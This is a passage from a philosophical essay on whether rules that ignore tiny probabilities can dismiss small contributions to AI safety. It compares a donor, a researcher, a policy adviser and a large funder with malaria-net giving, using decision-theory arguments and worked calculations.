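The continuum argument is an objection to every rule that ignores a chance of something good because the chance is too small. Almost everyone would accept a 99% chance of saving 10 people over saving one person for certain, and about a 98% chance of saving 100 people seems better still. Each further step multiplies the number of lives by 10 and the probability by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the probability is just under one in a million. After 6,000, it is less than 10⁻²⁶, and the prize is 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ lives. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain.

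Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) makes the steps even harder to refuse. The second option saves 10 billion people with a probability of 99.9999%, and each later step lowers the probability by only one part in a million while increasing the prize enormously. It takes about 13.8 million steps for the probability to fall to one in a million. Russell reports that Beckstead and Thomas concluded that anyone who accepts transitivity must be either fanatical or "timid", meaning they refuse some tiny loss of probability however much the prize grows.

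Rules that ignore tiny probabilities are timid near the threshold, meaning that they can reject a far larger benefit because its probability is slightly lower. If the threshold t is one in a million, state discounting counts a 1.005-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people but ignores a 0.995-in-a-million chance of securing 12 trillion lives. It would still ignore the second chance if the number of lives were a trillion times larger.

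Barrett answers that the argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. People accept that "heap" is vague rather than conclude that one grain is a heap. If "negligible" is vague too, no single step in the continuum will seem to cross the line, although the sequence crosses it somewhere. Barrett therefore accepts the trade only when both probabilities are clearly too large to neglect.

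This is a good reply to the continuum argument, and Wilkinson concedes that denying one of the steps has no obvious drawback except being counterintuitive. But vagueness doesn't help a researcher whose δ is near the threshold, say 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, decide whether to take the job.

### The two islands

Kowalczyk argues for a limited kind of fanaticism without asking anyone to accept a lower chance of a larger benefit. In the example, a volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and one with four. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 3-in-15 chance of rescue. If it heads for the large one, each has a 4-in-15 chance, so all five should want it to go there.

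The captain then finds the address book. One person would still survive on the first course, and four or none on the second. It shouldn't matter who they are, so the large island remains the better choice.

The argument still works with three million people on the large island and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. When nobody knows who is where, heading for the large island triples everyone's chance of rescue. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives would presumably take the higher of two tiny chances of survival if they gave up nothing to get it. Kowalczyk's conclusion conflicts only with rules that discount tiny probabilities when judging what is best overall.

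For AI safety, this suggests that a δ of one in a billion is worth eight of the eight billion lives now at stake, without counting future generations. Kowalczyk cautions that if an expert puts a chance at 1 in 80 quadrillion, a margin of error of only 1 in 100 quadrillion means the true value could be anywhere from a fifth of that estimate to almost twice it. People may therefore be right to hesitate over a particular long shot even if fanaticism is true.

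### Fanatical verdicts or preferences that go in a circle

Some lotteries, such as Pruss's random number machine, consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a discounter needs a way to decide which small probabilities to keep. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every way of doing this either produces fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected value or leads to circular preferences.

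Tail discounting has the first fault, as we saw when Pascal's hopes of heaven meant the rule required him to pay the mugger. In Barrett's version, a tail discounter saves 1,000 lives for certain rather than fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ lives. But if there is already a 1% chance that so many lives will exist anyway, she funds the research. Her decision depends on something she cannot influence, which in Wilkinson's version of this complaint could even be an event in ancient Egypt.

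Rules that compare differences have the second fault. Barrett, who credits the idea to Cibinel, describes three options for someone who ignores probabilities of 5% or less.

| | 90% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose she starts with Cold. Switching to Medium brings an extra $50 and a 5% risk of losing the million, which she ignores, so she pays a little to switch. Switching from Medium to Hot brings another $50 and another 5% risk, so she pays again. Going from Hot back to Cold costs her $100 but gives her a 10% better chance of the million, which is too large to ignore, so she pays a third time and is back at Cold.

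She could avoid the circle by always comparing her options with Cold, where she began. Hot would then carry a 10% risk, and she would stop at Medium. But two people with the same possessions and choices could then get different advice because they started in different places. A donor would also have to decide which state of the world counts as the start, and no state is the obvious choice for AI risk.

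### Tarsney's impossibility theorem

Tarsney proves that the problem extends beyond particular rules. He considers anyone who opposes fanaticism in general. Such a person thinks that, for some large enough benefit and some small enough probability, she should always prefer getting the benefit for certain to shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. This attitude underlies the thought that a sure good must be better than a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction.

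The theorem is that this attitude is incompatible with three assumptions:

- **Acyclicity.** Nobody's preferences should go in a circle.
- **Minimal dominance.** If one outcome is better than another, a person should prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- **No best outcome.** However good things are, they could be better.

A matching theorem about losses replaces the last assumption with the claim that things could always be worse.

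The proof constructs a series of trades. To keep the series short, suppose the probability is 25%, and measure each outcome by the number of large benefits it contains.

| | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one benefit in every column and then takes five away in a single column. A person with the attitude Tarsney describes accepts every trade, because she gains a sure benefit and gives up only a 25% chance of something better. After four trades she has four benefits for certain, but she started with five. By minimal dominance she prefers the starting point, so her preferences form a cycle. The trades can always add benefits because no outcome is the best possible.

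With a probability of one in a million, the same result takes a million trades, and someone following quantile discounting would accept every one. A society would be making much the same kind of trade if it allowed a million AI projects, each bringing a sure benefit and adding one in a million to the risk of catastrophe.

Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the easiest of the three assumptions to give up, but that doing so would still be a serious drawback. The drawback is smaller if it takes many steps for the person's preferences to form a circle. Someone who ignores only differences smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ can avoid any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could easily exploit her. At Buffon's threshold, 10,000 steps are enough to form a circle.

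Tarsney doesn't conclude that everyone should be a fanatic. A similar proof supports a weak form of fanaticism, but it assumes that a person always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Tarsney is inclined to reject that assumption and recommends incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. A person facing the trades in the table might start with only one preference, for five sure benefits over four. She may accept the first three trades, treating each choice as a commitment to rank the new option at least as high as the old one. She then refuses the fourth trade, because those commitments rank what she holds at least as high as five sure benefits, and therefore above four.

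On this view, Shivani may choose either a sure good or a tiny reduction in extinction risk without being irrational. Her earlier choices limit her later ones, but the view doesn't settle which she should make first.

### Fanaticism has money pumps too

People who count every probability have their own problems, most of them connected with the St Petersburg game. For someone who puts no upper limit on value, the game is worth more than any prize it can pay. Barrett, following work by Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, describes how to exploit this. Suppose such a person has a ticket for one game, and a seller offers her a ticket for another, played with a different coin, in which every prize is a dollar larger. She pays a little to exchange them. The seller then plays the new game and tells her she has won, say, $9. The old ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she will pay a million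 dollars to get it back. She would do this whatever the new ticket had won. A discounter gives the game only a modest value, so she can't be exploited this way.

The problem gets worse when infinite value is possible. If a person can't rule out that some act would bring about infinitely many happy lives, fanaticism and very modest assumptions together imply that she should pursue that possibility ahead of every finite good. She would have no reason to prefer AI safety to whichever religion or speculation about physics seemed slightly more likely to deliver an infinite reward.

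Russell shows that one of the main arguments for fanaticism also undermines itself. It relies on separability, the principle that pooling donors' choices violates. Suppose lottery W has a ½ chance of creating 2 happy lives, a ¼ chance of creating 4, a ⅛ chance of creating 8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each outcome has one fewer happy life, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

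Now let an extra coin flip decide how many lives X and Y create. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's result. On tails, they swap. This gives X and Y the odds described, but together they always create twice W's result. Two copies of W create the same total, so they can't be better than X and Y together. Therefore, whether or not one is a fanatic, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle used to judge W better.

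Russell finds that restricted versions of the principles still support fanaticism, but he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Barrett replies that restricting the principles removes the reason to believe in separability. If separability holds only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, the possibility that an ancient Egyptian once played a St Petersburg game could affect what a donor should do today.

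### Which failures matter for a small contribution

Barrett concludes that moderates, who reject fanaticism, do no worse than fanatics on any of these tests and have the advantage of agreeing with common sense. This defence doesn't settle which moderate rule to adopt. That choice determines whether Shivani's gift counts, and the rules that ignore it fail different tests from the one that counts it.

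| Test | State and baseline tail discounting (ignore the gift) | Tail discounting (keeps it) | Expected value (keeps it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the stochastically dominant option | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never ranks options in a circle | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Satisfies Independence | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sets aside what the choice can't affect | Passes | Fails | Passes for finite gambles |
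| Refuses large sacrifices for tiny changes in risk | Passes | Fails when the risk is middling | Fails |
| Avoids the St Petersburg money pump | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Quantile discounting also ignores the gift. It respects stochastic dominance but ranks options in a circle.

Someone who wants to dismiss Shivani's gift as too unlikely to matter therefore has to accept a rule that sometimes ranks a worse lottery above a better one or ranks lotteries in a cycle. Barrett leans towards baseline tail discounting (which he calls difference-making discounting) and accepts this consequence, because separability and stochastic dominance conflict anyway and he would rather keep the idea that distant events don't matter. Shivani could point out that this conflict appears only in games with infinitely many possible prizes, while his preferred rule already gives bad advice in an example with five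 columns and a thousand lives.

A tail discounter who keeps the gift has less to explain, but she can't claim to have escaped fanaticism about extinction risk, for the reason Tarsney gave.

### When one is unsure whether to discount

Given these results, a reasonable person may not be confident in any rule. One proposal is to treat the rules like uncertain outcomes and average the values they give an option, weighting each value by one's confidence in that rule. Suppose Shivani is 90% confident in state discounting and 10% confident in expected value. She can save two people for certain or make a gift with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ when 12 trillion lives are at stake. State discounting values the gift at zero and expected value values it at 1,200 lives, so its weighted average is 120 lives. Saving two people is worth two lives under both rules.

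The gift is the better choice as long as her confidence in expected value is above 1 in 600. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, a confidence of 1 in 500,000 is enough. Whatever her confidence, a large enough future makes her choice depend on the most fanatical view, even if she thinks that view is almost certainly wrong.

An opponent of fanaticism will object that this method is fanatical too, since it lets a theory with a small probability of being right outweigh all others if the stakes are high enough. Any stranger theory that promised still more would also take precedence. She could ignore theories in which her confidence is below some threshold, but 10% confidence in expected value is far above any threshold anyone has proposed. She could instead apply the threshold to the chance that expected value is correct and the gift also prevents a catastrophe, which is 10⁻¹¹. But that would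 use state discounting to decide whether to use state discounting, just as the averaging method uses expected value to choose between expected value and its rivals.

Other methods don't depend on the size of the stakes. Shivani could follow the rule she thinks most likely to be right and save the two people. She could also divide her money according to her confidence in each rule and give $1,000 to AI safety. That share would stay the same no matter how many future lives someone promised her. Dividing works better for a donor than for someone choosing a career, who can't easily spend a tenth of each week on a second profession.

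It also matters whether she thinks discounting is required or only permitted. If she is unsure whether to accept expected value or a permissive view like Nicholas J. J. Smith's, giving to AI safety is not a mistake on either view, while choosing the surer good is a mistake if expected value is correct. If she thinks Monton may be right that people must discount, and her chance of helping is small enough to ignore under his rule, either choice could be a mistake.

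## Four contributions tested and compared with malaria nets

A contribution that passes a rule's threshold still has to do more good than the same money or time would do elsewhere. People who give to AI safety often compare it with insecticide-treated nets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Kosonen put the cost of saving a life with nets at a little over $4,000, so Shivani's $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives.

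### What nets achieve

Newer figures are close to that. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell last updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the net programmes GiveWell funded in 2022–2024. At that price, $10,000 saves 1.8 lives. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should avert about 67,000 deaths. That is a lower price of roughly $4,100 per life, or 2.4 lives for $10,000. Using it favours nets in the comparison.

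Each net is a gamble too, although people call nets the sure option. An additional net costs about $6, so at $4,100 per life it has about a 1 in 690 chance of saving somebody. A gift of $10,000 pays for nearly 1,700 nets and, if their effects are independent, has about a 91% chance of saving at least one life. None of the discounting rules excludes this gift. Even with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a state discounter should count any gift of more than 41 cents to nets.

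The evidence for malaria nets is also much better than the evidence for AI safety. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports a comparison of neighbouring households on either side of provincial borders, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. Recent net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. The price per life saved is still uncertain. The middle half of GiveWell's estimates of the grant's cost-effectiveness runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, a fourfold range. Estimates of what $10,000 does for AI safety differ by a factor of 80.

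### How much of the future to count

Most of the 12 trillion lives in the larger estimates of Shivani's impact lie far in the future. Kosonen considers the objection that once people ignore unlikely futures, such as those with space settlement or digital minds, too few future lives remain for AI safety to beat nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, Shivani's δ is 10⁻¹⁰. Her gift therefore matches 2.5 lives saved by nets if a catastrophe would prevent

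2.5 / 10⁻¹⁰ = 25 billion future lives.

That is a modest number. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, about 137.5 million are born each year, so 25 billion are born in 182 years. Kosonen leaves out the next hundred years, so the expected number of years humanity survives after that must be at least 182. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, an expected lifespan of 265 years is enough.

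This allows for a very dangerous world, since an expected lifespan of 265 years means a 0.38% risk of extinction each year, or about 31% per century. Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes of every kind this century is only one in six. If the risk of extinction were one in six in every century, the expected number of people living after the first hundred years would be about 63 billion, and Shivani's gift would be worth 6.3 lives.

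The result also doesn't depend on a small chance of an immensely long future. At a yearly risk of 0.38%, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting 2,000 years, which is above Buffon's threshold. The first 2,000 years account for 264 of the 265 expected years, so a tail discounter who ignores anything longer loses almost none of them.

Work on other risks is harder to justify. Kosonen calculates that humanity's expected lifespan must be at least about 900,000 years for $10,000 to do more good against pandemics than through nets. For asteroids, it must be at least about 600 million years. The objection therefore has some force against those causes, but not much against AI safety.

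In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future holds up well if people maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. People who ignore tiny probabilities can't count those payoffs, but Kosonen's figure of 25 billion lives requires only that humanity survive a few more centuries on Earth.

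### If the danger never passes

The figure of 12 trillion lives assumes that humanity will last another 87,000 years, an estimate based only on natural risks such as volcanoes and asteroids. Someone who thinks new technology is very dangerous can't take that for granted. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should often place *less* value on reducing it, because a species that faces high risk in every century probably has a short future.

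His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Let W be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r, and then has that century's value and the same prospects as before:

W = (1 − r)(v + W).

Solving this gives v + W = v/r, which is the value of surviving the present century. A contribution that lowers this century's risk by δ is therefore worth

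δ × v / r.

If the risk r is 0.1% in every century, survival is worth a thousand centuries of human life, compared with only five if r is 20%. A given absolute reduction in risk, δ, is therefore worth 200 times as much to the optimist as to the pessimist. If a contribution instead removes a fixed fraction f of the risk, δ is f × r, and the contribution is worth f × v however high the risk is, where v is the value of one century of human life.

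On Kosonen's population figures, a century contains 13.75 billion lives. If the risk stays at 20% per century, Shivani's gift is worth 10⁻¹⁰ × 13.75 billion / 0.2, or about 7 lives. Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the gift's value by more than 99%, from 1,200 lives, but the gift is still worth almost three times as much as nets. Nets would be worth more only if the risk were above about 57% in every century.

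The reduction is smaller if the danger eventually passes, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He shows that this makes a large difference only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should make a great effort to survive, since a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die before the year is out, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

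His model also shows how much Shivani's gift is worth under different assumptions about the danger:

| What happens to the risk | Lives at stake | Value of Shivani's gift at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 69 billion | 7 lives |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 1.9 trillion | 190 lives |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 11 trillion | 1,100 lives |

If a dangerous period lasts 42 centuries, with a 20% risk in each, humanity's chance of surviving the whole period is below 1 in 10,000. A tail discounter using Buffon's threshold would then ignore the safe future that follows.

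### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, because it comes from new technology and future technology will probably be more powerful. He finds that people who hope humanity will become wiser rarely explain how this would make the risk many times smaller. He takes more seriously an economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. But in the model behind that argument, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about AI and engineered diseases think it comes from technology itself.

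He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that can manage other risks. This is a large omission in deciding whether to support AI safety, because people in the field often hope that well-controlled AI will help with everything else.

A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that persist from those that come with a transition. The chance of a nuclear war adds up for as long as countries have nuclear weapons. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be more like a single dangerous period, after which much of the risk is gone. The author thinks there is a 5% to 10% chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

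The essay also points out that nobody knows the yearly risk, and that this uncertainty makes a long future more likely than a single middling estimate suggests. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% per year, the chance is 37%. If the two rates are equally likely, the chance is about 18%.

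The 5% to 10% figure is only one person's judgement, but Shivani needs much less. If there is a 5% chance that 12 trillion lives are at stake and a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, her gift is worth about 67 lives. A person who otherwise counted only people alive today would need just a 1 in 750 credence in the longer future for the gift to beat nets. That credence is above Buffon's threshold, so a tail discounter could not dismiss the longer future as too unlikely.

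### Counting only people alive now

Some people give no weight to preventing the loss of future lives, or don't want their choice to depend on guesses about the coming centuries. They can count only the eight billion people now alive. If a catastrophe would kill them all, Shivani's gift is worth 0.8 lives when δ is 10⁻¹⁰, a third of what nets achieve, and 80 lives when δ is 10⁻⁸, more than thirty times what nets achieve.

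The size of the gift doesn't affect this comparison. With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, the cost of saving one present life in expectation is

$1 billion / (p × 0.01 × 8 billion) = $12.50 / p.

| Baseline risk p | Cost per present life through AI safety | Lives saved by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | 0.8 |
| 0.12% (sceptical group) | $10,400 | 1 |
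| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300 | 3 |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | $250 | 40 |
| 10% | $125 | 80 |

If malaria nets cost $4,100 per life saved, AI safety beats them when the risk, p, is above about 0.3%. If nets cost $5,500 per life, the break-even risk is 0.23%. GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for only $3,500, which raises the break-even risk to 0.36%, just below the superforecasters' estimate. On these inputs, the median researcher should clearly prefer AI safety and the sceptical group should prefer nets, even though neither is considering distant generations.

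Counting years of life instead of lives would strengthen the case for nets somewhat, because most of the people they save are small children. Suppose a child saved by a net gains 60 years and the average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose 40. The break-even risk then rises from 0.3% to about 0.46%, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate, so nets would do more good if that estimate is right.

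A more serious doubt is whether $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.1%, the break-even risk is 3%. If it removes only 0.001%, nets save more present lives than AI safety even if catastrophe is certain, so people who think AI is extremely dangerous but safety research is nearly useless should buy nets.

The threshold rarely matters for a tail discounter who counts only present lives. Buffon's threshold could exclude the catastrophe only if p were below 0.01%, but nets are already the better choice when p is 0.3%.

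### The smallest gift that counts

State discounters have the opposite problem, because the threshold can exclude a gift that would easily beat nets. On the same inputs, a gift of G dollars has

δ = p × 0.01 × G / $1 billion.

Setting δ equal to the threshold t gives the smallest gift that counts:

G = t × $100 billion / p.

| Baseline risk p | Regulators, 1 in a million | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 |
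|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $690 million | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $69 million | $1 billion |
| 10% | $1 million | $6.9 million | $100 million |

At Monton's threshold, five cents is enough even if p is only 0.1%.

With these inputs, the regulators' column also gives the price of one microdoom. At the newer estimates of $1.2 million and $5 million, fairly wealthy individuals can reach the regulators' threshold alone. Reaching Buffon's threshold would take 100 microdooms, or $120 million to $500 million at those prices.

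Pooling donations complicates this. Suppose 10,000 people each give $10,000 to a fund whose manager decides how to spend the $100 million. At a baseline risk of 10%, a state discounter using the regulators' threshold should see no value in any of these gifts. But a manager who follows the same rule should think that spending the total on AI safety is enormously valuable. The money and its effects are the same, but the conclusions differ because the manager decides how to use the whole sum, while each donor decides about only $10,000.

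### Four people at a baseline risk of 10%

In footnotes, Kosonen allows that for some large donors and some people who work directly on a problem, the chance of making a difference may be too large to ignore. In July 2022, Kosonen's example of a large donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

This section compares Shivani with three people who have more influence. If the baseline risk is 10%, only the eight billion people now alive count, and nets save a life for $4,100, then Shivani's δ is 10⁻⁸.

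The researcher is about to join a field of 5,000 people. The logarithmic model's reduction of 20 percentage points is impossible if the risk is only 10%. Suppose instead that the ideal workforce of 100,000 would remove half the risk, or five percentage points. One more person then has

δ = 0.05 × ln(5,001 / 5,000) / ln 100,000 ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁷.

This assumes that nobody equally good would have taken the job. If she turns it down, she can earn more elsewhere and give $50,000 a year to nets for 40 years, which would save about 490 people.

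The policy adviser works for a minister who will soon decide whether companies must pass independent safety tests before they release their most capable AI systems. Nobody has published a δ for such a person, so these inputs are invented. Suppose the requirement would remove 2% of the risk and the adviser can raise the chance that the minister approves it by one percentage point. Then

δ = 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

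The adviser could instead use the same influence to try to win public money for a net programme as large as GiveWell's in the Congo. Such a programme would avert 67,000 deaths, so a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of being funded would avert an expected 670 deaths.

The funder has $100 million, which would give a δ of 10⁻⁴ if spent on AI safety or save about 24,000 people if spent on malaria nets.

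| Test | $10,000 donor | Researcher | Policy adviser | $100 million funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| State discounting, Buffon | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts, exactly on the line |
| State discounting, Condorcet | Ignored | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| State discounting, regulators | Ignored | Ignored, narrowly | Counts | Counts |
| State discounting, Monton | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
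| Tail discounting, any of these thresholds | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| State discounting with pooled choices, Buffon | Counts | Counts | Counts if the whole campaign adds at least 5 points | Counts |
| Present lives saved in expectation | 80 | 7,000 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| Lives saved by the alternative | 2.4 | 490 | 670 | 24,000 |

Whenever a contribution counts under state or tail discounting, it beats malaria nets by a wide margin. This would change at a lower baseline risk.

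### The donor and the funder

Under state discounting, no baseline risk is high enough to bring Shivani's gift up to the regulators' threshold. She would have to give $1 million to reverse the verdict. Pooling with everyone who supplies the next $1 billion would also be enough, even at Buffon's threshold, as long as p is at least 1%. For a tail discounter who counts only present lives, the verdict depends on the baseline risk, and nets are the better choice if that risk is below 0.3%.

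The funder saves lives at the same price as Shivani, but has 10,000 times as much money. At Buffon's threshold, a very small change in the assumptions reverses the verdict. If p is 9.9% instead of 10%, the whole $100 million counts as worthless under state discounting. A small allowance for diminishing returns has the same effect, and is hard to avoid when other funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

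Under baseline tail discounting, which counts only the part of δ above the threshold, the funder would need to give slightly more. At a baseline risk of 10% and Buffon's threshold, AI safety beats nets once the gift reaches about $103 million.

A gift can pass the threshold and still save fewer present lives than nets. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, the funder's δ is one in a million, which just meets the regulators' threshold, so a state discounter should count it in full. But the gift would save only 8,000 present lives in expectation, while nets would save 24,000. The funder should choose nets unless future lives also count.

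Nets can absorb that much money. The Congo grant was nearly three times as large, and GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* sets a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. But GiveWell worries that becoming the main funder of nets in the Congo could lead others to give less. A funder who accounts for the displacement of other money in AI safety should also account for it in malaria.

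### The researcher

The researcher falls just short of the regulators' threshold. Her work would count if the baseline risk were 11.5% instead of 10%, or if the field had 4,300 people instead of 5,000. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, and existing headcounts differ by far more than 700 people. A state discounter who uses this threshold therefore has no good way to decide whether to value her career at 7,000 lives or at zero.

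Accounting for replaceability weakens her case and makes the verdict less borderline. If 70% of her work would have happened without her, δ falls to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the baseline risk would have to be about 38% for her career to count.

Under tail discounting, her choice depends on the comparison with nets. If she is irreplaceable, AI safety research saves more present lives than her donations would as long as p is above about 0.7%. If 70% of the work would have happened without her, p must be above 2.3%. She needs a higher estimate of the risk than Shivani does because she has to give up $2 million in donations.

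She could also give that $2 million to AI safety. With Greaves and MacAskill's inputs and a 10% risk, the donation would have a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than twice that of her career and high enough to count at the regulators' threshold. This doesn't show that she should stay out of research, because the two figures come from different models and much of her money might arrive too late to help. But a state discounter who plans to ignore her career should at least consider whether her lifetime giving would count.

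### The adviser

The adviser's one advantage over the others is being able to see how close the decision is. A donor can't know whether AI safety spending is near a tipping point, but an adviser may know that a minister is undecided and which objections matter. The most important input is how much the advice changes the chance of approval. If the advice adds five percentage points instead of one, δ reaches Buffon's threshold. If it adds less than a twentieth of a point, δ falls below the regulators' threshold. That may be true even for a senior adviser if the minister has already decided.

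The comparison with nets is less sensitive to the baseline risk because the adviser can affect a decision that applies to a whole industry. With these inputs, safety testing saves more people alive today than the net programme does, unless p is below about 0.04%.

The adviser also has to be right that the policy helps. Testing requirements could slow careful companies while less careful ones move ahead. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the requirement lowers the risk by 2% and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The adviser then has a 14-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 6-in-a-million chance of causing one, for a net δ of 8 × 10⁻⁶. At Condorcet's threshold, about 6.9 in a million, state discounting ignores the chance of causing a catastrophe and so overvalues the advice. If the policy is as likely to do harm as good, the net δ is zero, and the adviser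 should work on the nets instead.
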